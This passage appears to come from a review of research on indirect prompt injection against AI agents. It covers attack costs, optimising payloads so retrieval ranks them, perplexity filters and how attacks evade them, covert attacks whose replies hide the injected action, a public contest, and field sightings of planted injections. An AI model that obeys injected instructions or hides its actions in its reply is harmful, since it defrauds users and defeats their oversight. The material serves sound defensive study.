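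Converting queries to dollars requires the length of each query and the price of the model. Providers usually charge different rates for text the model reads and text it writes, and less for text it has recently processed. In *Agent Against Agent*, about 80% of the attacking model's input qualified for this discount. Converting GPU hours to dollars requires the type of GPU and its rental price, but an attacker who already owns the GPU pays mainly for electricity.

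An attack that costs little money can still take a long time. The Fun-tuning attack on Gemini cost under $10 but took 15 to 60 hours. An attacker preparing one payload for wide use could easily wait that long, but the attack would be too slow to exploit an email thread that will be over by the afternoon.

### Getting the text retrieved

Most of the experiments described so far put the payload where the agent was certain to read it. This is realistic for an assistant that summarises all of a user's unread mail, but less so for an agent that searches thousands of documents and reads only the top few results, because the payload has to rank among those results to be read.

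In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured this obstacle in search systems built on an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that the system can return the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. They used 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, with 100 ordinary queries for each. For each query, they planted one malicious text and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. Text they had not optimised for retrieval never appeared there in any collection.

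They then optimised the text for each query. In most collections it reached the top five almost every time, and in harder ones, such as the web-search collection MS MARCO, it typically did so more than 80% of the time. The optimisation took up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model and cost $0.21 per target query with models from OpenAI or Voyage AI, and up to $0.76 with one from Alibaba. At these prices, one GPT-5 query from *Agent Against Agent* costs as much as about 7,000 embedding calls.

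The $0.21 covers one target query, so an attacker who wanted to cover 1,000 unrelated questions would pay about $210, even with a universal payload. The attacker also has to predict what users will ask, but not the exact wording. When Chang and colleagues reworded the queries, the retrieval rate fell by less than 10% in most collections.

The attacker also has to know or guess which embedding model the system uses. Text optimised on a small Qwen embedding model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's. Text optimised on OpenAI's model did much better, averaging 74% across the models tested. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embedding search with other kinds of search, or that use a second model to reorder the results. Either feature might make the attack harder or more expensive.

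Retrieval is also only the first step in an attack. In one test, an email assistant running on GPT-4o retrieved the optimised text every time, but ran the attacker's code in only 2–4% of trials. In a system that divided the work among several agents, the rate was 72–80%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted it because another agent had sent it. The cost per retrieved payload can therefore be far below the cost per successful attack.

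### Costs that published figures leave out

Failed searches use up queries too, but averages often exclude them. *IterInject* (2026) describes an attack that repeatedly revises a payload to make it work, tested on 248 cases for each model. The attack succeeded in 86 cases on GLM-5.1 and 237 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In those successful cases, the first success took an average of 6.21 tries on GLM-5.1 and 1.62 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This roughly fourfold difference leaves out the tries used in failed cases, which were much more common on GLM-5.1.

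Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker gives up on a case after ten tries. The 162 failures on GLM-5.1 then add 1,620 tries to the 534 used in successful cases, for an average of about 25 tries per success. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the 11 failures raise the average only to about 2.1. By this count, attacking GLM-5.1 takes about 12 times as many tries per success as attacking DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

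A median can mislead in the same way when it leaves out failures. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search with a limit of 800 queries per scenario and reported the median number of queries before the first success, counting only scenarios where the search succeeded. For GPT-5 Mini protected by Spotlighting, a defence that marks off untrusted text, the median was 73.5. But the search succeeded in only 47% of scenarios, so with failures included, it had still not succeeded in the median scenario after 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues report the success rate beside the median, but quoting 73.5 alone makes the attack look easier than it was.

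Some reported costs leave out services that the researchers already subscribed to or used for free. *Agent Against Agent* puts the training cost of its method, PIMiner, at about $20, excluding the use of a Claude Code subscription. Without the subscription, most of the cost would come from queries to the attacking model, since the method relies on a strong and expensive one such as Claude Opus 4.7. The $20 estimate is fair only for subscribers with usage to spare, and it could become too low even for them if the provider changed its limits.

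A partial cost figure is useful if its limits are clear. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one round of training on two consumer GPUs took about 25 minutes on one set of tests and 7 minutes on another, and states that these times exclude validation, final testing and waiting for outside models. Its dollar figures cover only the model that writes the final payloads and use the same rates for every method. It does not compare total costs because the available records for the competing methods are insufficient.

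Human effort is the hardest part of an attack to measure, and most studies leave it out. Nasr and colleagues note that existing automated attacks need extensive tuning. This takes skilled people time, which a count of queries or GPU hours doesn't include. Much of this work only has to be done once. Damianakis and Psounis, for example, released their software and the attacks it generated, so a later attacker could start from those without repeating the research.

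When people write the payloads themselves, the number of attempts is a poor measure of the labour involved. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 tries. An automated search can make 31 attempts in minutes, while a person might spend an afternoon on them. Nasr and colleagues ran a separate contest with $20,000 in prizes, but prize money doesn't measure labour either, because most entrants win nothing and many take part for interest or practice. A usable estimate would need the hours that all participants worked, including those who never succeeded.

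## Measuring how natural a payload reads

A payload is useless to an attacker if a filter blocks the email containing it or the recipient deletes it. Attack papers therefore often describe their payloads as natural, fluent or stealthy. These words can refer to several properties, and a payload can have one without the others. Researchers usually measure fluency with perplexity.

### Perplexity

A language model works through a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicted the text overall. If a text has n tokens and the model gave them the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then:

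perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Suppose a language model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their negative natural logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If it had given every token a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000.

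A payload's perplexity depends on which model scores it, so a perplexity figure means little without the model's name. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025), a study of jailbreaking, compared several scoring models and found that some were better than others at separating attacks from harmless prompts.

### Short odd passages in long documents

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a long ordinary document can hide a short strange passage. Suppose a 1,000-token email contains ten tokens of an attacker's gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000, and the other 990 tokens have a perplexity of 20. The whole email has a perplexity of about 21, so a filter that scores the whole email could not distinguish it from ordinary mail.

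Scoring the text in windows solves this problem. The filter calculates the perplexity of each short run of tokens and keeps the highest value. Mura and colleagues used a sliding window of ten tokens, which covers tokens 1 to 10, then 2 to 11, and so on. In the example, one window lines up exactly with the gibberish and scores 5,000.

Some earlier filters cut the text into fixed blocks instead. If a block boundary fell in the middle of the gibberish, the blocks on either side would each be half ordinary text and half gibberish and would score only about 316, so both would pass a filter with a threshold of 1,000.

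When only the highest window value is kept, a long text is more likely than a short one to score high by chance, because it has more windows. A threshold that works for short chat messages may therefore block too many web pages. Shi and colleagues also point out that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and that no single threshold or window size may suit every kind of text. This is a serious drawback for a coding agent, which reads mostly code and similar text.

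### Four meanings of "natural"

| Property | What it means | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical fluency | A language model finds the wording predictable | Perplexity, for the whole text or by windows |
| Relevance to the task | The payload fits the user's request and the text around it | No standard measure; one option is the perplexity of the instruction given the text before it |
| Invisibility in the source | A person who opens the email or page does not notice the payload | Show the source to people and count how many notice |
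| No trace in the reply | The agent's final answer does not reveal what it did for the attacker | Check the replies from successful attacks |

A payload often has one of these properties without another. In the Bing demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, a person viewing the web page could not see the instructions on it. Hiding text this way doesn't change its wording, so a perplexity filter would give it the same score as if it were visible.

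In the product-listing attack from Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the seller's text is relevant and visible to anyone, and the agent openly recommends the product. The user sees the recommendation but no sign that it resulted from an attack.

### Token noise and readable prose

Hofer and colleagues show two payloads, one from GCG and one from TAP, that made an agent running on Qwen3-4B send the same unauthorised email in the same AgentDojo task. The user had asked who else was invited to an event. The GCG payload contained the attacker's request in plain English, surrounded by unrelated words, punctuation and fragments of code. The TAP payload was a short, grammatical order that claimed an administrator's authority.

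GCG's search does not favour readable text. TAP, in contrast, uses a language model to write its candidates, and language models mostly produce text that is predictable to other language models.

GCG's strings are easy to pick out by perplexity. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites 2023 measurements by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. The Beam Search method that Shi and colleagues used on Gemini produces a readable request followed by a tail of random tokens. Average perplexity over the whole text is most misleading for mixed payloads like these.

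TAP's prose is fluent but conspicuous. A person who opened the calendar entry in the AgentDojo example would find an urgent order addressed to a machine. Low perplexity helps a payload get past a statistical filter, but it is weak evidence of whether a human reader would become suspicious.

### Fluent text from a white-box attack

White-box attacks can produce readable text, although GCG, which uses the model's weights, produces gibberish. Mura and colleagues developed LatentBreak, a white-box attack that rewords a forbidden request while keeping its meaning, and uses the model's internal activity to choose among the possible wordings. On the open model Qwen-7B, its prompts were only 6% longer than the original requests.

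The researchers tested it on 159 harmful requests, with a perplexity filter using a sliding ten-token window. They set the threshold so that the filter flagged 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. The table shows the results on Qwen-7B. AutoDAN, another white-box method, evolves long, readable templates.

| Attack | Access | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | None | 43.4% | 42.8% |
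| GCG | White-box | 79.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | White-box | 61.6% | 0.0% |
| TAP | Black-box | 69.8% | 20.1% |
| LatentBreak | White-box | 87.4% | 83.7% |

Qwen-7B is an easy target, since it answered 43.4% of the harmful requests without any attack, while Llama3-8B answered none. Against Llama3-8B, LatentBreak succeeded on 28.3% of the requests without the filter and 23.9% with it.

The filter reduced the success rate of GCG and AutoDAN to zero on all 13 models in the study. The sliding window matters for AutoDAN because its long templates have a low average perplexity but contain short, unusual passages that the window detects.

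LatentBreak is a jailbreak, so its success rates don't apply to agents, but it shows that an attacker who has a model's weights can use them to find predictable text.

An attack that needs little access can also produce unnatural text. The random respelling search that Shi and colleagues ran used only whether each attempt worked, and it produced visibly garbled text. On conversations not used in the search, the attack's success rate against undefended Gemini 2.0 rose from 4% to 32%.

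| | Reads as ordinary language | Looks garbled |
|---|---|---|
| Uses weights or a numerical signal | LatentBreak | GCG, Beam Search |
| Uses only the model's output | TAP | Random respelling |

A defender who learns that an attack is white-box still has to look at its payloads to know whether a perplexity filter might help.

### Fitting the payload to its surroundings

A well-written instruction can still be out of place, such as a sudden request for a coffee advertisement in a document about a city's land area. *TopicAttack* (2025) examined whether injection works better when the text leads up to the instruction. In its attack, a language model writes an invented conversation that moves gradually from the document's subject to the attacker's.

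The researchers measured the perplexity of the injected instruction within the model's whole input. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so the same instruction can have a lower perplexity when the preceding text leads up to it, as it did with TopicAttack's lead-in.

They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it processes new ones. For each attack, they divided the average attention on the injected instruction by the average attention on the user's instruction. TopicAttack had the highest ratio on an undefended model and on models trained with either of two defences. Attacks with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

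TopicAttack was much more successful than the five handwritten attacks it was compared with. On 510 agent test cases with GPT-4.1, it succeeded 78.6% of the time, while the best of the others succeeded 55.7% of the time. The gap was wider on a Llama3.1-8B chatbot with SecAlign, a training method that teaches a model to prefer the user's instruction to an injected one. TopicAttack's success rate there was 90.7%, compared with 4.2% for the best alternative.

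These results don't prove that low perplexity caused the success. The payload also includes a reminder meant to keep the model following the injected instruction, which doesn't smooth the change of subject. Without that reminder, success on the SecAlign-trained Llama3.1-8B fell from 90.7% to 59.9%. On the older Llama3-8B, also trained with SecAlign, the full attack succeeded only 0.4% of the time. A smooth transition seems to help a good deal on some models but hardly at all on others.

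The measurements also do not show that the payload would pass a perplexity filter. *TopicAttack* tested four defences, none of which was a perplexity filter, and such a filter would score both the invented conversation and the instruction. Most people would probably find it odd to see a conversation between a user and an assistant in the middle of an article about a city, but *TopicAttack* did not test this.

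### What the user can see in the reply

Few users will read every page and email that their agent reads, so its final reply may be their only chance to notice an attack. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) divides successful attacks into overt ones, where the agent's reply mentions the injected action or reveals its effects, and covert ones, where the reply gives no sign of it. The overt and covert success rates add up to the ordinary attack success rate.

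GPT-4o labelled the replies, given the user's task and the attacker's goal. It labelled a reply overt if, for instance, the reply mentioned an account number that only the attacker could have introduced. Its labels agreed well with those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and human reviewers, though the human reviewers did not check every defence condition.

They ran 949 AgentDojo pairs on each of four models. The table compares "important message", AgentDojo's strongest existing attack, with ICoA, which Lee and colleagues designed to produce covert successes. The covert share is the covert rate divided by the total success rate.

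| Model (no defence) | Important message: total | Covert | Covert share | ICoA: total | Covert | Covert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 79% | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 54% | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 50% | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 83% | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

ICoA had the highest covert rate on all four models. On three of them, this was because it succeeded more often overall, and a smaller share of its successes stayed hidden than with the older attack. The hidden share rose only on LLaMA-3.3-70B.

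Even attacks not designed for concealment were often covert. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, about five in six successes of the "important message" attack left no trace in the reply. Other attacks were much easier to notice. ChatInject, which imitates chat-template markers, succeeded in 32.1% of runs on LLaMA-3.3-70B, almost exactly as often as ICoA, but its covert rate was only 2.6%, a difference that total success rates don't show.

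Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful runs of the older attacks to find out what separated covert attacks from overt ones. In about 68% of the covert runs, the agent returned to the user's task after carrying out the injected action, while in about 71% of the overt runs, it wrote its reply right after that action. The reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last, so whether the user learns of an attack can depend on the order of the agent's work, even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

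A defence can reduce successful attacks and still leave the remaining ones hard to see. Task Shield, which checks each tool call against the user's request, cut ICoA's success rate on Qwen3-235B from 55.4% to 11.2%, but covert attacks made up 10.8 of the remaining 11.2 percentage points.

These figures cover only the final reply to a single request. Users might discover the attack later in a longer conversation, and some agents show their intermediate steps as they work. A log of tool calls would also record the injected action, even if the reply omitted it. But an attack can succeed without being concealed. If the agent reports that it has transferred money to a stranger, the money is already gone when the user reads it. The 464-person contest described earlier also scored concealment, so researchers are beginning to treat it as part of an attack's strength.

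### A perplexity filter on Gemini

Shi and colleagues tested a perplexity filter with Gemini 2.0 Flash, setting the threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless texts. The attacker tried to make the agent copy the user's passport number into a calendar event. The researchers first used payloads found by searching against the undefended model, then repeated the searches with the filter in place. The table gives the success rate of the best payload from each method.

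| Method | No defence | Filter, payload from undefended model | Filter, payload adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100.0% | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |

The filter made almost no difference to TAP, which is unsurprising because TAP's prose is so predictable. Shi and colleagues expected the filter to be useful only against Beam Search, because of its random tokens, but the best Beam Search payload still worked 97.8% of the time, which is harder to explain. Success rates fell most for Actor-Critic, whose payloads are readable.

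Part of the explanation may be that the table shows only the best payload from each search. The researchers had also tried a perplexity filter on Gemini 1.5, and there they tested it on all Beam Search payloads. It detected between 68% and 90% of them, depending on the model under attack, with at most 1% false positives. Windows of 20 tokens gave the best balance, detecting 81% of payloads with no false positives and about 90% with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

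A filter can detect most payloads of a certain type and still fail against an attacker who tries several. If it catches 80% of them and the attacker tries ten, the chance that at least one gets through is about 89%, assuming the filter catches or misses each one independently.

Adapting the search to the filter helped only Actor-Critic, while the adapted TAP and Beam Search payloads did worse than the originals. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended system can give the search poorer guidance without being safer. Attackers can use whichever payload works better, so the higher of the two figures is the one that matters to a defender.

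This test shows that the filter is unreliable even against token noise, the attack it should be best at catching. When the search ran with the filter in place, it still found a Beam Search payload that succeeded in 68% of runs. The test gives no evidence that adaptation makes token noise harder to detect, because the best unadapted payload already got past the filter.

### Fluent prompts and the August 2026 audit

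In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six jailbreak defences, including a perplexity filter. They tested prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open models and tried five thresholds for the filter. Many of the prompts asked the model to play a role or imagine a scenario. The filter's perplexity check flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

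The figure of 3,000 overstates the evidence because it comes from only 100 prompts, each counted once for every combination of model and threshold. A filter that flags no prompts at its most sensitive threshold will also flag none at the other four. Zero detections among 100 prompts is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%.

The outcome also follows partly from the choice of prompts. Pratap and colleagues wanted to study "semantic" jailbreaks, which they define as fluent text with ordinary perplexity. A filter that looks for unusual perplexity should miss such prompts by definition. Still, the prompts came mostly from places where people share jailbreaks they expect to work, and nobody had optimised them against the filter. The filter's inventors had warned that it fails on prompts written by people.

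The audit and the Gemini test both found that readable attacks pass, but Mura and colleagues' filter stopped most of TAP's successful jailbreaks. They attribute this to the wordiness of TAP's prompts, which were several times longer than the original requests and contained local spikes in perplexity. The way they set the threshold may also have contributed. Their harmless examples came from collections of chat prompts, and if these were mostly short, the longer attack prompts had more windows that could exceed the threshold. On a mailbox full of long newsletters, the same threshold could flag far more than the intended 0.5% of harmless text.

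### Deciding whether a perplexity filter is worth having

A windowed filter catches most unmodified token noise, including nearly everything GCG produces in its standard form, and sometimes an unusual passage in otherwise readable text. It also takes little computation, and Shi and colleagues note that it might add none, because a model calculates token probabilities anyway. Used alongside other defences, it forces attackers to give up the crudest automated methods.

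That benefit is modest, because attackers lose little by switching to readable payloads like TAP's, which did better than GCG's in the main tests by Hofer and colleagues. A vendor that reports a high detection rate for its perplexity filter may have tested it mainly on GCG strings. The same filter could detect almost none of the payloads written by a language model.

False positives also add up faster for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent may read 20 documents to answer one request. If a filter has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one document in about 18% of such requests. An agent that stops whenever this happens would fail those legitimate tasks, and one that drops the flagged document might leave out something the user needed.

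## Comparing laboratory attacks with competitions and real cases

Researchers, or software they wrote, produced most of the payloads described so far. People who attack agents for prizes or profit may work differently. Competition results and text found on real websites and in email help show whether published attacks resemble other people's attacks.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public contest called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with support from several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published in March 2026, reports the results. In this contest, mentioned earlier, 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models in three weeks, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

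The contest had 41 scenarios. Eighteen involved ordinary tools such as email and shopping, 15 involved coding, and eight required the agent to operate a computer through screenshots. Four of the 41 belonged to a pilot round, so the published success rates cover the other 37. The harmful action was always close to the agent's normal work. For example, an attacker might try to make an agent sorting email mark an urgent contract deadline as read.

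Participants had only black-box access, but they knew much more about the task than a stranger sending an email would. They could read the whole conversation before writing the payload, and they knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off the separate filters that normally protect their models.

In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply concealed it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. Success depended only on the action in seven scenarios and only on the reply in the other two.

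### Success rates in the contest

Every model failed some of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, and participants broke it in all 37. Scores on a difficult science test did not reliably predict which models would resist attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

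The concealment rule lowered these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts also passed the check on the reply. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about 24% of such attempts passed. Counting every harmful action, as AgentDojo does, would therefore have given about twice the rate for Gemini and four times the rate for Opus.

The contest's rates also cannot be compared with those Hofer and colleagues reported for TAP. Their 4.5% on GPT-5 is the success rate of finished payloads, each tried several times. The contest counted every attempt, including early drafts, and participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging. Finished payloads succeeded much more often. When the contest's researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half worked again.

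*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes its results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single injection, because participants knew so much about each task. That bound is reasonable for an average stranger but not for a skilled and patient attacker, since the success rates average experts with beginners. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, an average of nearly 4,800 each. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the contest, so the participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

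### Transfer of human-written attacks

The researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, but only 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

An attack's chance of working on other models depended heavily on which model it had first broken. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 25–64% of the time on weaker models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

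This could also explain why the GCG payloads that Hofer and colleagues prepared on a small Qwen model transferred poorly to GPT-5 and Claude. Human-written attacks on a much larger Qwen model also failed on Claude, so the poor transfer may be partly due to preparing attacks on a vulnerable model. Someone judging a transfer claim should therefore check how well the original model resists attacks, because a payload that works on a resistant model is a greater threat to other systems than one that works on a vulnerable model.

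The contest may exaggerate this pattern because participants could try an idea on one model and adapt it for another. Some of the attacks that eventually succeeded against Opus may have developed from attacks that already worked on other models.

Some payloads also worked across many tasks with only small changes in wording. The largest group of near-identical attacks contained 63 submissions, all written by one participant, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A person with no access to a model's internals can therefore write universal payloads, though this participant could still adjust the wording to each scenario.

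### How the competitors wrote

The researchers labelled each attempt with the tactics it used, about four on average. Roughly half of the attempts gave the agent a seemingly valid reason for the harmful action, and about 30% imitated the formatting of a system prompt. Only about 9% used encoding, invisible characters or similar disguises. Most tactics had success rates between 3% and 4.3%, so no single tactic explains the results.

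In this respect, the competitors' payloads resemble TAP's prose more than GCG's nonsensical token strings. But the paper does not report their perplexity, and a filter might flag imitation formatting even when the surrounding sentences are fluent.

### Sightings, demonstrations and losses

Outside competitions, reports of prompt injection "in the wild" mix three kinds of evidence. A sighting is planted text found on a real page or in a real message. It shows that somebody wrote an injection and may have tried to use it. A demonstration shows that an agent can obey such text under conditions a researcher arranged. A confirmed loss requires evidence that a deployed agent read the text, acted on it and harmed somebody.

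Demonstrations also vary in their strength as evidence. According to BeyondMachines, the security company Radware showed that a single crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out private data from a user's Gmail inbox without the user clicking anything. This is strong evidence that the product was vulnerable at the time, but it does not show that a criminal had used the attack. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* tested an email summariser with no defences, so its result is weaker evidence about commercial products, which usually have some.

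### Reports from 2026

Several organisations published field observations in 2026. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, reported in March. Google published a report in April, as did the security company Forcepoint, with Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang published an academic study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the same month. In July, Check Point Research published its *AI Security Report 2026* and Zscaler published *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

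| Source | Sample | Detection method | How elaborate the text was | Deployed agent known to have obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Company telemetry of unstated size; 12 cases described | Not described in detail | Mostly simple persuasion; one page held 24 injection attempts | None |
| Google | Monthly web archives of 2–3 billion pages each | Phrase search, then Gemini, then human review | Mostly simple; some search manipulation was more intricate | None |
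| Sewani | Company telemetry; 10 cases described | Four trigger phrases, then analysis | From one-line jokes to layered imitation of system text | None |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus targeted searches | 3,963 phrases, then validation with manual review | Highly repetitive; 54 templates covered 95% of cases | None |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns | Not described in detail | Fake sites built to rank well in searches | None |
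| Check Point Research | Prompts seen by the company; number not in the summary | Length of malicious payloads | Not described | None |

Some losses may be missing from the last column. Most of these organisations examined planted text and could not see the agents that later read it. The victim of a covert attack might not notice it either. To confirm a loss, an investigator would generally need the agent's logs, which outsiders rarely have.

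### Planted text on the open web

Prompt injections still appear to be rare on the web, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described it as gradually filling up with traps for AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million addresses. Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts. The number of hosts is a better guide to how many people are planting injections, because a single site can add hundreds of pages to the total by repeating one line on every page.

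Many of those people were not trying to harm anyone. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections, including those found through targeted searches. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material from automated collection, and about 3,100 were meant to expose AI bots, for instance by asking any AI reader to include a certain word in its response. The largest group, nearly 8,900, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage. Only 13 were meant to extract data. One injection could count towards more than one purpose.

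Google found a similar mixture of pranks, advice to AI summarisers, self-promotion and attempts to keep agents away. It found few attempts to steal data or destroy files, and judged that most came from individual website owners running experiments or playing jokes. Detections in its malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the count, so the increase could be a few pages or many.

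Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they had found could influence models. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 distinct injections, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received a page as plain text, which removes the code that would have shown them the injection was hidden.

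Some of the apparent resistance came from software limits. Raw pages were often too long for the model, and about a quarter of the runs that used them ended in an error. The test also measured only what the models wrote, so it does not show whether an agent with tools would have acted on the same text.

### Scams aimed at agents

The security companies found more cases of attempted fraud. Unit 42 described a page advertising military-style glasses, with hidden text intended to persuade an automated reviewer to approve the advertisement. The page disguised the same message in many ways, so a filter that caught one copy might miss another. Unit 42 called this the first reported real-world case of its kind, but did not know of any deployed advertising checker that had been fooled by such an attack.

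Unit 42 ranks its cases by the severity of what the attacker intended. A hidden line telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if no agent with a database ever visits the page. Data destruction was the intent in 14.2% of the cases in its telemetry, but this figure doesn't measure the damage done.

The campaigns that Zscaler found took more preparation. One used a fake documentation site for a Python library, with search-friendly keywords to attract AI agents and hidden instructions for them to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler linked the site to ten GitHub repositories that pointed to similar sites. In the other campaign, a site impersonated a cryptocurrency service and included instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official one.

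Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, then ran it on 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. With four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent paid for the fake licence. In the cryptocurrency test, no model accepted the fake site as genuine when it was also given the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given other web sources but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given only the fake site. These demonstrations used real planted text, so they are more realistic than most laboratory tests, but the agent was Zscaler's own.

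The payments received by the cryptocurrency wallet named on the fake documentation site do not establish that an AI agent paid the attacker. They were larger than the amount the site asked for, and Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier schemes. Even a payment of the requested amount could have come from a person, because the site showed human visitors the same payment options.

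### Email and the market for attack tools

Researchers have less evidence about email, partly because they cannot search private inboxes as they can search the web. In May 2026, Check Point Research noted that phishing campaigns were using invisible text to get past AI-powered email filters. The text targeted the filter, and the attack still relied on a person falling for the phishing message.

Check Point Research reported in July that detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. It interprets this as a sign of growing indirect injection, since attacks delivered through documents and other content tend to be longer. But length is only a rough indicator of where a text came from, because a user can paste in a long jailbreak and a short email can carry an indirect injection. The figure also counts only detections,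 so it doesn't measure how often agents followed the malicious instructions.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, and that developers were still refining them. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported prices starting at about $150 a month for services that produced malicious emails and PDF files. These advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but not that the tools work. Several of the techniques were still experimental, and Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using them widely.

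Yaniv Miron, a Proofpoint researcher quoted by IT Brief New Zealand, said that most reporting on prompt injection still came from research and speculation rather than observed attacks. Steve Wilson, another specialist, told ReversingLabs that he had seen no evidence of routine, large-scale attacks by email.

### What detection counts miss and what they include

The web searches began with known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so a payload that avoids those phrases never reaches the later stages of review, however dangerous it is. Such a search would probably miss the product listing that Wang and colleagues tested, which could pass for ordinary marketing. It could also miss polite requests written for one particular agent.

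Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task directly. But they had searched for phrases typical of such overrides, so the result is weak evidence of how often people use subtler methods. They present their count as a lower bound and note that it also misses images, many texts in other languages, and sites that show the payload only to AI agents.

The same phrases appear in a lot of harmless writing. Google found that most matches from a simple search were educational material about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 43% of their initial matches in Common Crawl. Unit 42 opens its own report by asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational, and a search for text addressed to AI systems could easily pick up that notice.

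Manual review removes most of these false alarms, but it cannot always reveal the author's intention. Among Sewani's ten cases, one asked for a poem about corn and another for repeated mentions of cows. A third mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise. A fourth was labelled as AI "funnies", which Sewani takes to be a disguise in case somebody inspected the code, though the label could equally have been accurate. Sewani concludes that attackers are using the technique across the web, while Google looked at similar material and saw mostly pranks and experiments.

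Adding the reports together would also count some cases twice. A site asking agents for $5,000 through PayPal appears in both Unit 42's and Sewani's lists, and a site selling running shoes appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's.

Even the share of hidden text depends on how each study defines "hidden". Khodayari and colleagues classed 87% of injections as invisible to users, whereas visible text was the most common form in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%. About half of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' study were in technical headers that browsers never display. Their study also counted text as hidden if it had low contrast or lay outside the visible part of the window, while Unit 42 counted text in a page's footer as visible.

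### The access and effort of real attackers

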